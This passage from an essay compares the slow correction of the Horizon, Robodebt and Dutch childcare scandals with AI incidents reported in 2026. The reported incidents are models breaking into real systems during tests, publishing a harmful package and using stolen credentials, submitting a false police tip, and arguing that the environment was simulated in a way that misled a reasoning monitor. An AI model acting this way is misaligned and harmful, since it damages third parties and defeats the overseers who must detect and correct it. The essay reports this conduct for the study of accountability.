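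*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the assumption that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Companies racing for the lead may accept errors to move faster. The essay also disputes the idea that AI systems will have to prove reliable on less important tasks before anyone trusts them with consequential ones, noting that the American armed forces already use AI widely. The benefits case shows a further weakness in that idea, because the claims agents did prove reliable on real payslips and failed only after the data firm began to send something else.

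Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in human control partly because they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) casts some doubt on that prediction. It reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, which had been far behind a year or so earlier. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. The AI Futures Project expects AI to do this, so much of the dispute is about whether and when it will happen.

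Speed alone would change which remedies work, even if AI never concealed anything. If the agency's daily count of wrong decisions rose by 10 percent a day, the total would be under 1,000 after the first week but over 300,000 after 60 days. Noticing the problem in that first week would then matter much more than settling the argument about fault sooner. An investigation would take too long, but a circuit breaker could stop the system in time if somebody had chosen the right thing to measure and set the limit low enough.

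## How long correction took in recorded failures

Official inquiries have reconstructed three failures in which public bodies wrongly demanded money from thousands of people. An inquiry can obtain documents and question witnesses, so it can often establish who knew about a fault and when. In all three cases, someone inside the organisation had recognised the problem years before the demands stopped.

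### Three public scandals

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Bugs in the software could make it look as though money was missing. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up any shortfall, and the Post Office took many of them to court. Prosecutors wrongly charged about 1,000 people, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports that the affair may have led to more than 13 suicides.

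Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments. Welfare recipients had to report their earnings each fortnight. The scheme took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported earning nothing, so she appears to owe the government money.

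The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably because many people received a demand but had not paid it.

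The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs. From about 2005 it made many parents repay a whole year's support over small mistakes, such as paying slightly too little of their own share, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

Only the Dutch case involved a learning system. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that had learned from past applications which new ones were likely to contain errors. The model considered, among other things, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The model influenced who came under suspicion, but the demand for a full year's money came from a strict reading of the law that officials had adopted before the model existed.

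Horizon and Robodebt were ordinary software, and anyone with a calculator could have found the fault in Robodebt. Matthias excuses people who cannot predict what a learning machine will do, but his argument does little to explain any of these delays.

### What happened to the warnings

Fujitsu's engineers knew more about Horizon's bugs than anyone at the Post Office, but this knowledge did not reach the courts. In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had testified as an expert without mentioning bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but the people it had helped convict did not see the advice until 2020. Contractors played a smaller part in Robodebt. In 2017 the consultancy PwC drafted a review of the scheme, which the government paid for, but never delivered a final version.

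Managers had reasons not to pass on bad news about Horizon, because if its figures were unreliable, so were the convictions that depended on them. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Witnesses were very reluctant to accept this. Even if some of them did not know, an organisation that uses its software's output to prosecute people has a duty to find out whether that software makes errors.

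In Australia, the pressure was to save money. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, described in her preface how far public servants would go to help ministers find savings. The preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, also mentions "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

In all three countries, a lawyer gave a serious written warning years before the victims benefited from it. The Australian warning came before the scheme, Robodebt, had started. The Department of Human Services designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the welfare legislation. In November 2014, Social Services received legal advice that averaging did not comply with the law. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the commissioner found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

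In September 2017, lawyers at Social Services looked for advice that would justify the averaging, when outsiders were already questioning whether it was legal (Neilson, 2023, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). The following year an outside law firm drafted an opinion that the averaging was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

A lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers put the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

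Courts both prolonged these failures and helped to end them. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster on trial therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that would have revealed one. In 2019, 555 subpostmasters, who could afford experts because they sued together, persuaded the High Court that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

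Australian tribunals recognised the problem much earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite inquiries by several oversight bodies and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging. The government did not appeal against the tribunal decisions, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The scheme stopped only after the government conceded a Federal Court test case in November 2019.

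A benefits office could do the same without any bad intent. If it corrects the recorded income of each claimant who appeals but never asks why so many records are wrong, it can settle hundreds of appeals without fixing the fault in the software.

People knew enough to act in all three cases, so none is a good example of a responsibility gap. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, wrote in *We apologise unreservedly* that many people had made harmful choices over two decades. He wrote this as part of an apology, and it would be a poor excuse. The involvement of so many people made it harder to work out who had contributed what, but some of them were still to blame.

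Investigators have still been slow to reach individuals. In July 2025, more than 25 years after the first branches received Horizon, the Post Office inquiry was giving those it might criticise a chance to respond (obiterj, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry*). Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a report on six people connected with Robodebt in March 2026, after deciding not to hold public hearings. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, but most of its ministers stayed on as caretakers for a year, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

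### AI incidents disclosed in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion with its own AI models. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

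Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had been able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

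Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the mistake came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing partner that had built the test environments. Either company could have checked the connection before the tests or read the records afterwards. Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible, following the engineering practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame.

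This is roughly how correction should work when no culprit has been identified. Anthropic could halt its tests and begin repairs without first settling how much of the misunderstanding was Irregular's fault. But Anthropic owned the tests and could stop them without anyone's permission, while the benefits office has no such power over the data firm.

The search also shows that a complete record is of little use if nobody reads it. Anthropic had kept a transcript of every run, so the evidence of the April incident had been available for about three months. Anthropic's September report disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the July search had missed. Staff found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

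Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the three incidents in the July account. The model's reasoning included an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated it as correct. An office that uses one AI system to check another should test whether the checker can detect an error that comes with a plausible explanation.

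The September report corrected Anthropic's explanation as well as its count. In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, and had said the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

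If the internet connection had been the only fault, Anthropic and Irregular could have fixed it by isolating the tests. Under the later diagnosis, the repair also requires better training, which only Anthropic can provide, and the company did not find a single root cause in its training. The quick disclosure let the victims start repairs sooner, but it also gave the public an explanation that Anthropic revised six weeks later.

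A separate incident involved Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does by default. The institute published its own report on 4 August.

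In October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases from evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says some involved websites of US government agencies and the known cases had minimal impact. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check how serious the cases were.

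On 18 July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The 81 days between the tip and the report include both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to report it.

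The delay did no apparent damage because the spam filter caught the tip. If the tip had reached a detective, she could have spent nearly three months on a false lead. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives and that the department said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to prevent false reports. Anthropic said it was changing its training. It also restricted some kinds of internet access during tests, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

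Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

### A package removed within an hour

In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package during a test. It published the package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's automated security systems, not Anthropic, removed it after about an hour.

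PyPI could act this quickly because its software constantly looks for harmful packages, without waiting for a complaint, and its operators have full authority over what the registry offers. They did not need to know who had published the package or why. A mistaken removal would also have done little harm, since they could have restored a harmless package.

Fifteen systems had installed the package before it was removed, and one of them belonged to a security company whose login credentials the model obtained and used. PyPI could not warn the company that an AI model had its credentials, because only Anthropic had the transcript. Anthropic did not begin notifying the affected organisations until 27 July.

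A circuit breaker at the benefits office could also hold back further letters, but the office would still have to find and repay everyone who had already lost money.

### The delays compared

The main dates and outcomes are as follows.

| Case | Harm began | Someone inside knew | Harm stopped | Victims got redress | Number harmed | Who was held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About 2000 | By 2010 at the latest | Prosecutions ended about 2013 | First settlement in 2019; claims continued in 2025 | About 1,000 people prosecuted; about 10,000 may be owed redress | The Post Office; the inquiry had not yet reported on individuals in July 2025 |
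| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2014 | November 2019 | Settlement in 2020, with more money agreed in 2025 | More than 500,000 people | The government; a report on six people followed in 2026 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2005 | By March 2017 | 2019 | From about the start of 2021 | About 40,000 parents | The government, which resigned; no prosecution of the tax authority |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | January 2026 | July and August 2026 | Each run ended by itself; all tests stopped on 23 July | Help with repairs from late July | At least four organisations | Anthropic, which took on the repairs |
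| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | A single event | None needed | No apparent victims | Anthropic |
| PyPI package | Between April and July 2026 | PyPI's software detected it within about an hour | After about an hour | Help with repairs from late July | 15 systems | Nobody at the time; later Anthropic |

The dates for Horizon's prosecutions and the estimate of 10,000 people come from Costa Calida Radio's *Inquiry Finds ‘Unacceptable Conduct’ Behind Post Office Horizon Scandal*. The date for inside knowledge is 2010 because the inquiry's finding concerns the first version of Horizon, which the Post Office replaced that year, though some people knew much earlier.

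In the public scandals, most of the avoidable delay came after somebody knew about the problem. A department had received advice that Robodebt was illegal before the scheme began. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the delay came before anybody knew, and the company stopped the tests within a day once it started looking.

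Part of the difference is how much each organization had to lose by admitting its mistake. The Post Office would have had to reopen criminal convictions and repay people it had accused of theft. Australian ministers would have lost savings they had already budgeted. Anthropic had to interrupt some tests and accept bad publicity, two days after a competitor had made a worse disclosure. Its record doesn't show what it would do if thousands of people had large claims against it.

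The victims also differed in whether they knew something was wrong. Subpostmasters and welfare recipients knew straight away that the figures were wrong, and many complained, but the authorities trusted the computer over them. The organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing, so they could not complain. Better monitoring would help with the second kind of failure. For the first, an institution has to treat repeated complaints as evidence about its system, not only as separate disputes.

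The evidence for the two groups of cases isn't equally strong. The Australian royal commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. The dates for when Anthropic first knew come from the company itself, so the comparison could make Anthropic look quicker than it was. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with wide access to the company's transcripts and staff, and may revise these dates.

Redress took longer where the losses were harder to measure. Australia could refund much of the Robodebt money within about a year of the court ruling because it had records of what each person had paid. No record gives the value of a subpostmaster's years in prison or lost reputation. A first settlement of almost £58 million in 2019 went mostly on legal costs, and some victims died before they received compensation, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume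 1 Rapid Read* (2025). The Dutch government tried to avoid such delays by offering each recognised parent at least 30,000 euros before working out individual losses.

Building a new compensation scheme for each scandal also takes time. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* recommends a permanent public body to run such schemes for people wronged by public bodies. This would shorten the wait for compensation after a failure has ended, but would not end the failure sooner.

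### What so few cases can show

These cases became known because they were unusual in some way. Suppose 100 systems fail, staff quietly fix 90 of them within a week, and the other 10 run for five years and become scandals. Someone who studied only the scandals would conclude that correction takes five years, when it usually takes a week or less. Failures that nobody ever notices have the opposite effect. They make correction look faster than it is, because they have no end date and are left out of the tables.

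The cases cannot establish how long correction usually takes, or whether AI systems are easier to correct than older software. But Robodebt shows that institutions do not reliably stop a failure once someone inside knows about it, and PyPI shows that they can stop one without first finding a culprit.

Searching test records instead of waiting for complaints may reduce the bias. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found six that had entered real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. A collection of scandals can't provide such a rate. The rate was slightly too low because the search had missed the transcripts that contained the January incident, and it applies only to one company's tests.

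Public databases cover many more organisations. A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from news stories and public submissions. The OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, uses software to search the news for incidents. Both help researchers find recurring kinds of failure, but they have the same selection problem, because an error that a firm fixes quietly seldom becomes news. News stories also rarely include the date when somebody inside the organisation first knew, which mattered most in the three public scandals.

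Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, because they apply whether or not a journalist is interested. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. But the law's threshold was too high to cover even the Hugging Face break-in.

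The EU's AI Act is broader in that its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and its serious incidents include breaches of fundamental rights as well as injuries. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. But in late 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

Both deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they limit how long it can wait to report but not how long it takes to notice. A company that took seven months to find an incident like Anthropic's in January could still have met a 15-day deadline. A company that preferred not to report could also check for incidents less often. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. In the benefits case, the integrator would therefore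 have to collect information on how its claims agents performed at the office, and an inspector could ask why that information did not include how many payments were wrongly stopped.
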